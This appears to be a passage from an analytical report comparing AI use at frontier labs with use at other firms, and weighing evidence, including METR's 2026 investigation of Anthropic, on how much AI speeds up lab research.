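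Counting only Codex use could make the lag look much longer than it is. If three of a customer's ten engineers use Codex and three others use Claude Code, 60% use a coding agent, but OpenAI records 30%. Some of the rise in Codex use during 2026 may also come from people switching from other agents. The lag of seven or eight months is therefore for Codex alone, and the lag for coding agents in general is probably shorter.

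Job titles cause a smaller bias in the same direction. The customers' engineering group includes technical staff of every kind, some of whom write little software, while most engineers at OpenAI presumably write a lot. The group's five most common titles, led by "senior software engineer", cover only about a fifth of its members. Codex use is also an imperfect measure of agent use. In the week before 11 June, about 40% of Codex exchanges used no outside tool, while 21.9% of ChatGPT exchanges did use one, such as web search.

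Another bias has the opposite effect, making OpenAI's lead over ordinary firms look shorter than it is. Every organisation in the data pays for OpenAI's products, while only a quarter of American employers use AI at all. The study also leaves out these customers' staff who never open ChatGPT or Codex.

Token counts are also a poor measure of work done. Between November 2025 and June 2026, monthly output tokens rose 13-fold for the median lawyer at OpenAI and more than 50-fold for the median researcher, but that doesn't mean the lawyers did 13 times as much legal work. An agent writes out plans, commands and drafts that a chatbot would not, so switching to agents raises the count by itself. Companies can also distort the count, as Meta did in April when it introduced a leaderboard ranking teams by token use, which gave staff a reason to use more. These problems matter less for estimating the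 lag than for measuring productivity, because the estimates above are based on the share of tokens that came from Codex, and that share rises in both groups as they switch to agents.

### Labs against firms, or heavy users against the rest

Usage also varies widely among OpenAI's own customers. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, published in August 2026, ranks business customers each month by output tokens per active user. It calls the top 10% "frontier firms" and those between the 45th and 55th percentiles "typical firms". Frontier firms generated 2.6 times as many tokens per user as typical firms in January and 8.3 times as many in June.

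The gap was widest in information and technology, at 11.7 times, and narrowest in manufacturing, at 5.3 times. Typical firms used AI about the same amount in every industry, which suggests that a firm's industry explains less about how much it uses AI than how the firm has set itself up. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) also reports that the gap appears in firms of every size.

These figures show a widening gap, but they don't track the same companies over time. OpenAI redoes the ranking every month, so a firm can enter the top tenth after one unusually busy month and drop out the next. The ratio would also grow if a few firms began running agents on a large scale, since agents use far more tokens than chat. Some of the rise from 2.6 to 8.3 probably reflects those firms adopting agents, and doesn't necessarily mean that typical firms' use stayed flat.

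The top tenth of customers still looked much more like other customers than like OpenAI.

| Share of active users each week | Typical firms | Frontier firms | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used a plugin (a bundle of skills and connections to other software) | 9% | 21% | 95% |
| Used a skill | 3% | 19% | 96% of Codex users |

The heaviest users are a much smaller group than a tenth of all customers. Data from Ramp, a company that handles business spending, show them better because Ramp doesn't sell AI models and measures money actually spent. According to Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026), the median firm among its customers spent $16.32 per employee on AI in October 2026. Firms in the top 10% spent $801, and the median firm in the top 1% spent $10,200. The top 1% account for 80% of the money that Ramp's customers pay to OpenAI and Anthropic, and most of them are venture-backed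 companies in technology, finance and technical services.

OpenAI's figures for its researchers allow a rough comparison with these firms, whose spending of $10,200 per employee a month is about $490 per working day. The median OpenAI researcher's usage in October was worth $2,400 a day at customer prices, about five times as much. In early July, the median researcher's usage was worth only around $150 a day, while the top 1% of firms spent $9,873 per employee that month, or about $475 a day, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*. The median researcher passed $490 a day between early July and mid-August, so the heaviest-spending firms were only two or three months behind in October.

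That is a much shorter lag than the one for Codex, but the comparison has several weaknesses. A firm's spending per employee is an average, which a few heavy users can pull up, while the OpenAI figure is a median. One OpenAI researcher in ten used more than $23,000 a day in October. Even if the other researchers above the median used only $2,400 and those below it nothing, the average would be about $3,300 a day, nearly seven times what the top firms spent per employee. Ramp's figures also include money that firms spend on AI for their customers, such as support chatbots, rather than for staff. And OpenAI's figures cover only its research organisation, while Ramp's cover all of a firm's employees.

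Still, the differences between customers are far larger than any of these errors. The top 1% of firms spend over 600 times as much per employee as the median firm, while OpenAI's researchers spend five to seven times as much as that top 1%. Ramp's customers are more technology-minded than American businesses overall, as the Hindustan Times notes, so the median firm in the country probably spends less than $16 per employee. A few hundred venture-backed software firms seem closer to the labs than to other companies. The labs are probably only months ahead of these firms, but their lead over most others is hard to measure in time because those firms have hardly started using AI.

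### Whether the gap is closing

Between August 2025 and June 2026, the share of staff using Codex rose from about 40% to about 98% at OpenAI, and from almost zero to about 17% at its customers. The gap roughly doubled, to about 81 percentage points. OpenAI also reports that the number of non-programmers using Codex rose 189-fold at customer organisations over that time, against 12-fold among its own staff. The larger multiple doesn't mean customers were catching up, because they started from a very low base.

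The gap also widened among the heaviest users. From early April to June, daily agent running time for OpenAI employees at the 99th percentile rose by nearly 88%, compared with a rise of about 25% over the study period for the 99th percentile at organisations.

Customers seem to have deepened their use during 2026. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) followed firms that had bought ChatGPT Enterprise by June 2025. By March 2026, those firms generated about four times as many output tokens. They also report that nearly all enterprise output up to then came from ChatGPT and other tools that were not agents. By June 2026, the Codex agent produced 64% of enterprise customers' tokens. Measured in tokens, the switch to agents at customer firms therefore seems to have happened mostly in the spring, whereas at OpenAI it happened gradually over the previous autumn and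 winter.

Later figures suggest that use deepened further. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* reports that requests per active business user to its most capable reasoning models rose 3.5-fold between 20 April and 22 November 2026, while requests to all its models rose 1.4-fold. In a shorter period, from early July to October, the median OpenAI researcher's usage, valued at customer prices, rose about 15-fold. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because a request can be a one-line question or a day's work for an agent, but they give little sign that customers were catching up with the lab.

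In October, spending per employee rose by only 93 cents, or about 6%, at the median firm in Ramp's data, and was roughly flat among firms in the top 10%. At 6% a month, the median firm would need five and a half years to reach the $801 per employee that the top 10% already spend. Use grew faster than spending, however, because the average price per token fell by 21% in a month. Cheaper models could help slower firms most, since those firms are less likely to need the newest model.

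Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, expects the gap to close eventually. In Semafor's *The gap is widening between corporate AI adopters and laggards*, he compares it to the early years of the internet, when early adopters pulled ahead and the rest caught up once the gains were proven. Johnston and colleagues suggest that firms might catch up faster than they did with electrification, because trying a new way of working with agents costs little, whereas a factory owner had to rebuild the plant.

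Both arguments are about firms catching up with a frontier that stays still for a while. Electric motors in 1920 worked much like those of 1900, so a factory that adopted them late could copy one that had adopted them early. Labs have kept getting new models and tools every few months, usually before other firms do. A firm that now reaches the point where OpenAI was in late 2025 is still behind, because OpenAI has since moved on to running several agents per person. Other firms would catch up completely only if progress at the labs paused or if they learned to adopt each new model as fast as the labs do.

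## Whether heavier use of AI speeds up a lab's research

Labs use AI far more than most other firms, but heavy use doesn't by itself make research faster. Researchers could hand all their coding to agents and still wait as long as before for decisions, meetings and training runs. Speed is also harder to measure than use. A company can count tokens from its logs, but measuring *uplift* (how many times more a person or team produces with AI than without it) requires estimating what the same people would have done without AI.

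### Why fast adoption can have a small effect

Suppose a researcher spends 16 hours of a 40-hour week coding and the other 24 reading, planning experiments, interpreting results and attending meetings. If an agent makes the coding eight times as fast, the 16 hours shrink to two and the other 24 stay the same. The week's work then takes 26 hours, so the researcher is about 1.5 times as fast overall (40 ÷ 26). This calculation uses Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science. The earlier calculation for direction-setting used it too, and the table applies it to coding.

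| Share of time spent coding | Coding twice as fast | Coding eight times as fast | Coding takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.25 times |
| 40% | 1.25 times | 1.5 times | 1.7 times |
| 60% | 1.4 times | 2.1 times | 2.5 times |
| 80% | 1.7 times | 3.3 times | 5 times |

Once coding takes only two hours of the week, a better coding agent adds little. Doubling coding speed again would save one more hour and raise the overall speed-up from 1.5 to 1.6. If AI instead made the other 24 hours of work 1.3 times as fast, the speed-up would reach almost 2. This researcher would therefore gain more from modest help with reading, planning and analysis than from another doubling of coding speed.

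Computing power limits a lab in a similar way, because an experiment takes as long to run however quickly someone wrote the code. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, quotes a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

Speed-up of research = (speed-up of researchers)^0.55 × (increase in computing power)^0.45

If researchers worked 1.5 times as fast with the same number of chips, research would go only about 1.3 times as fast. This estimate depends on exponents that are informed guesses, and nobody has measured them well.

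Amdahl's law may also understate the gain, because it assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. When code takes less time to write, a researcher might test five versions of an idea instead of one. The gain is then larger than the hours saved would suggest, but only if the extra versions are useful.

### What staff say about their own speed

The simplest way to estimate uplift is to ask people. Anthropic's March 2026 poll, which gave the fourfold uplift estimate for Mythos Preview reported earlier, covered only projects staff would have worked on anyway, so respondents weren't supposed to count extra tools and tidying up.

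Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a true fourfold gain would make Anthropic just as happy to give up AI entirely in exchange for all its technical staff doing four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The essay considers a gain that large very unlikely. Anthropic's other statements also suggest a smaller gain. By Greenblatt's formula, researchers working four times as fast would slightly more than double the pace of research, but in April the company said that AI's effect was well short of a doubling. Anthropic also acknowledged that many respondents may not have thought carefully about possible biases in their answers.

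People can even be wrong about whether AI helps them. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers listed tasks, and METR randomly decided which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took about 20% longer with AI, yet the developers thought it had made them about 20% faster.

The trial ran from February to June 2025, before coding agents could carry out long tasks reliably, so it no longer shows how much AI helps. Kwa thinks the developers misjudged their speed partly because they had little practice with the tools, which isn't true of Anthropic's staff. The trial still gives good reason to treat self-reports with caution.

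METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why its results were unreliable. More and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who signed up, and it couldn't reliably measure the time spent by developers who ran several agents at once.

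A trial can understate the gain from AI if the developers who benefit most refuse to work without it. In a made-up example with 100 developers, AI cuts the time a task takes by 50% for half of them and by 10% for the other half, an average saving of 30%. If 40 of the developers in the first half refuse to take part, the average saving among the remaining 60 is about 17%. The new trial therefore probably understated the true gain. Kwa treats the refusals as a sign that AI was helping a lot, though developers may also dislike working without a tool they enjoy.

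In a METR (2026) survey of technical workers, the median respondent reported working about three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. The difference makes sense because people use AI most for tasks that are quick to hand over, which aren't always the ones that matter most. Respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 by March 2027.

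METR's staff gave lower estimates than any other group in the survey, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. If so, people's answers depend partly on what they have read about AI. Staff at a company that sells coding agents may tend to give higher estimates. METR also looked at some respondents' public work and thought the highest estimates were plausibly too high.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic also used a staff survey to support its conclusion that there was very little danger of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and causing a catastrophe. In May, METR criticised the survey for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. The report had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on its own tests of the model and the lack of any reports that it had automated a key area of research. METR recommended larger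 samples and more finely graded answers.

### What eight times as much code implies

Measures of output avoid some of these problems, and the best known is Anthropic's count of merged code. Engineers each merged a roughly constant number of lines per day from 2021 to 2024. By Kwa's account, the number was 2.5 times that level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Anthropic says it doesn't reward staff for writing more lines, so they had little reason to pad the count. Tom's Hardware notes that the figures are self-reported and unaudited, and that Anthropic published them days after filing to go public.

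Producing eight times as much code is different from coding eight times as fast. In the example above, the researcher coded eight times as fast but produced only 1.5 times as much code, because the amount of code grew in proportion to the rest of the work. If coding took half of everyone's time and the mix of work couldn't change, even instant coding could only double the amount of code. Anthropic's engineers increased their code output by far more than that, so they must be doing work that uses more code than before, or writing a lot of code of little value.

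In July 2026, Kwa tried to work out the uplift from the eightfold figure. His simplest model uses an economic formula called a Cobb-Douglas production function, in which research output depends on the quantity of code and the quantity of everything else:

Research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If other work stays constant and code rises by a factor of *M*, research output rises by a factor of *M*^β. With *M* = 8 and β = 0.5, the uplift is about 2.8. Kwa chose 0.5 because it was roughly the middle of what people he asked found reasonable. With β = 0.4, the share in the example above, the uplift would be about 2.3.

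The formula also assumes a particular value for how easily code can replace other work, for example when researchers run a quick experiment instead of debating what it would show. Kwa therefore tried a more general model that lets this value, σ, vary. When σ is low, more code is of little use without more of everything else.

| σ | How much faster coding must be | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
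|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (hard to replace) | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 (the simple model) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 (easy to replace) | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

The uplift comes out almost the same whether or not code can easily replace other work. If it can't, researchers spend less time coding and more on other work, so agents must be extremely fast to produce eight times as much code. If it can, researchers move most of their week into coding, and agents need to be only about five times as fast.

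That stability is partly luck. For values of σ near 1, changing σ shifts the estimate in proportion to (ln *M*)²/2 − ln *M*, which is zero when *M* is *e*², or about 7.4, close to Anthropic's 8. If the company had reported a threefold rise, the choice of σ would matter about six times as much.

The model still treats every line of code as equally valuable. AI probably speeds up routine code more than important code, and allowing for this lowers Kwa's estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI also tends to write more lines for the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, finished changes were between 1.2 and 2.6 times as long when developers could use AI. Adjusting for the middle of that range cuts the increase in code from eightfold to 4.4-fold, and the uplift to about 2.

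Some of the code is also for the extra tasks mentioned earlier, which engineers would otherwise have left undone. Tom Cunningham of METR calls these "Cadillac tasks", and Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that maps how a project's tasks depend on each other. Some researchers may enjoy working with agents and spend more time on it than the results justify. Kwa accepts all these objections to some degree but thinks their effects would have to be very large to bring the uplift below 2. His central guess is 2.5 from coding agents alone, and any help with other work would raise it.

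His colleague Nate Rush disagrees about how much the figure shows. Rush supposes that AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and that half of it is nearly worthless. Real output would then have risen only about 2.5-fold, and Kwa's simple formula would give an uplift of 1.6. Rush finds a doubling plausible for a single researcher but doesn't think any one measure can establish it.

Kwa's estimate is of how much AI speeds up researchers, and the lab's research as a whole would speed up less. By Greenblatt's formula, a researcher uplift of 2.8 makes research about 1.8 times as fast. Doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5, which according to Kwa basically requires AI to do more than 90% of the coding. This explains how he could estimate a researcher uplift above 2 while Anthropic said its overall progress was well short of doubling.

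One reader who replied to Kwa said their product team could test more ideas, and more cheaply, but found good ones about as often as before. The same could happen in a lab if researchers can test more good ideas than they have.

### Counts of experiments and automated work

OpenAI's count of experiments is a more direct measure of research than a count of lines of code. But the count reached its August 2026 record after the company's computing power had grown, and more chips allow more experiments even without agents. A researcher who ran ten experiments a month on 100 chips and now runs 20 on 200 has doubled the count without running any more per chip. The count also gives an unnecessary quick test the same weight as an experiment that changed a project's direction.

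Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures who does the work. By its ratings, Claude "led" 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Benjamin Todd, as quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, and that near full automation is plausible by the end of that year. However, Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. A rise this steep over six months is also an unreliable basis for a forecast more than a year ahead.

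The index also doesn't measure how much faster the work goes. If the work that fills 26% of hours took no time and nothing else changed, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of only about 1.35 times. The actual gain could be larger, because AI also helps with the work that people lead. It could be smaller if supervising Claude takes almost as long as doing the work did, or if the tasks Claude leads seldom hold up other work.

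### METR's investigation of Anthropic

In a November 2026 report, METR measured the pace of progress itself and then examined how much of any change was due to AI. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working on the project at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data.

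Besides benchmark scores, METR saw Anthropic's records of training efficiency, computing power, staff numbers, code output and spending on agents, as well as internal surveys and documents on research that AI had done by itself. It also interviewed about 15 people. Anthropic denied a few requests, and the interviews excluded some especially sensitive topics. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring acceleration worked closely with METR, so it had expert help but depended partly on the company's own analysis.

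METR's main measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR found that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the new rate, Anthropic would make about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

The result depends on which models are compared. In the spring, Anthropic fitted a line through the scores of its models up to Opus 4.6, and the line rose by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, or about five months of extra progress. Opus 4.7, a later but less capable model, scored only one point above it. A single strong model could be a fluke, so the newer unreleased models gave METR important further evidence that the faster pace had lasted.

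Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. METR offers two explanations for the 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making its later progress look faster than it was, which would weaken METR's result a good deal. Or other labs may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make the comparison unfair to Anthropic and leave the result mostly intact.

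METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. Most of the project staff held this view, but some disagreed. Many of the staff had not expected an acceleration, which makes confirmation bias a less likely explanation. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

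### Why METR credits AI

METR had thought a large acceleration unlikely because each gain in AI tends to take more effort than the last and progress depends heavily on computing power. To speed up anyway, a lab would need a big increase in some other input. METR is confident that training compute wasn't growing faster than before, which removes the most obvious explanation. AI use had grown enormously, and METR's interviews were consistent with a doubling of the pace. METR therefore guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls that number very uncertain.

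METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large part when progress first sped up in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since. Some of those other causes may still be at work. For example, Anthropic tripled its staff within a year, and new researchers can speed up progress without help from agents. METR had data on staff numbers and attributes about a fifth of the acceleration to causes other than AI, but its reasons for choosing that figure are hard to check because Anthropic cut parts of the original report, which was about 100 pages long.

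Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and rarely by making whole contributions on its own. This fits the evidence that people still choose the problems and supply most of the ideas. METR saw signs that independent contributions by AI would soon matter more, and it found no bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would clearly stop progress in the next 12 months. Its view of bottlenecks changed several times during the project, so it has little confidence in that finding.

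Self-reported productivity at Anthropic rose much faster than the measured pace of research. In informal Slack polls, staff who used the newest internal model in October said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. The Indian Express reports that this was double the figure staff gave for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae, METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

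| Period in 2026 | Staff's own estimate of uplift | Estimate of the company's overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| March–April | 4 times, with Mythos Preview | "Well short of" double (Anthropic) |
| Summer | About 6 times, with Mythos 5 | Not yet double (Anthropic, August) |
| September | None found | At least 1.5 times (Anthropic) |
| October | About 12 times, with the newest internal model | About double (METR) |

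By Greenblatt's formula, researchers working 12 times as fast would make research almost four times as fast, twice METR's estimate of 1.9 times. A 1.9-fold speedup corresponds to researchers working about 3.2 times as fast, which is fairly close to the 2.8 that Kwa derived from different data. The agreement is encouraging but rough, because the exponents are guesses and METR's baseline period already included some help from AI.

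### Whether Anthropic and METR disagree

Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5, released in September, reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 times and found no sustained doubling. About six weeks later, METR put the pace at about double (1.9 times). Both can be right, because "at least 1.5" is a minimum and the two measure different things. Anthropic's standard is a sustained doubling due to AI, while METR's figure covers every cause.

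If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone raises the pace to about 1.7 times. This is below Anthropic's threshold and above the minimum in its system card. It also roughly matches the 1.7 that Anthropic reported in its system card for Haiku 5.5, though that figure wasn't limited to AI's contribution. Anthropic could therefore fairly say in September that it hadn't confirmed a doubling. If the total is instead anywhere in METR's range of 1.3 to 3, AI alone would raise the pace to between about 1.2 and 2.6 times, so a doubling due to AI is also consistent with METR's data.

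The two organisations differ more over how Anthropic described its progress in August. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company's public risk report said AI made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic also lowered its confidence in that judgement because its tests were too easy to register further gains. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, with a central estimate of the speedup just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that the true figure might plausibly have exceeded 2. METR used figures in that version to calculate 1.97 for one of Anthropic's main indicators.

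The public report gives the speed-up only as below 2, which could mean 1.2. METR said "roughly two" would have been more informative, and that the public report overall "understates" the acceleration, as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a large acceleration as an early warning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed that warning threshold.

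Anthropic has reasons to favor either a high or a low estimate of how much AI speeds up its research. Investors may value a company more highly if its research is speeding up, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. But crossing a safety threshold could bring extra duties and criticism. Sam McCandlish said on 5 November that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, according to ETV Bharat.

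### The sceptics' case

Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks misrepresent what AI can do at work. Benchmark designers need tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong, so they leave out much of the vague and messy work in real jobs. Naam instead uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. He finds that the tasks AI can complete 80% of the time at OpenAI are far shorter than benchmark-based forecasts imply, and that their length grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than those forecasts predicted.

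This is a serious objection to METR's estimate, which relies on an index of benchmarks. METR says the index could overstate Anthropic's progress because it focuses on checkable tasks, and limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks. But it also lists evidence that the index has sometimes understated gains in real use. Naam can't settle the question for Anthropic, because Anthropic hasn't published comparable data and he uses little of what it has released.

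Agents can save time even if they succeed less than 80% of the time, although reliability makes a big difference. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and briefing an agent and checking its result takes half an hour. If the agent fails, the person does the task by hand. At the 46% success rate that OpenAI reported for tasks of this length in October, the task takes 2.1 hours on average, a speed-up of 1.4. At March's 23% rate, the speed-up would have been less than 1.1, and at 80% it would be 2.7. So even if Naam is right that agents are much less reliable than benchmarks imply, a lab could still gain a useful amount from them. The calculation assumes that people notice every failure, and an undetected mistake in an experiment can waste far more time than the agent saved.

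Evidence from ordinary software developers supports the sceptics more directly. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised developers' coding activity by up to 180%, but releases of finished software by only 30%. Most of the extra coding evidently didn't lead to more finished products, as Amdahl's law predicts when testing, design and decisions still take as long as before.

These figures offer a rough check on Kwa's estimate for Anthropic. In his simple formula, a 180% rise in coding (2.8 times as much) and a 30% rise in releases (1.3 times as many) correspond to a β of about 0.25, half the value he assumed. With that β, Anthropic's eightfold rise in code gives an uplift of about 1.7 instead of 2.8. The true β for these developers could be higher, because 180% is the top of the range. Research may also gain more from extra code than a software product does, since a researcher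 can learn from an experiment that never becomes part of a release.
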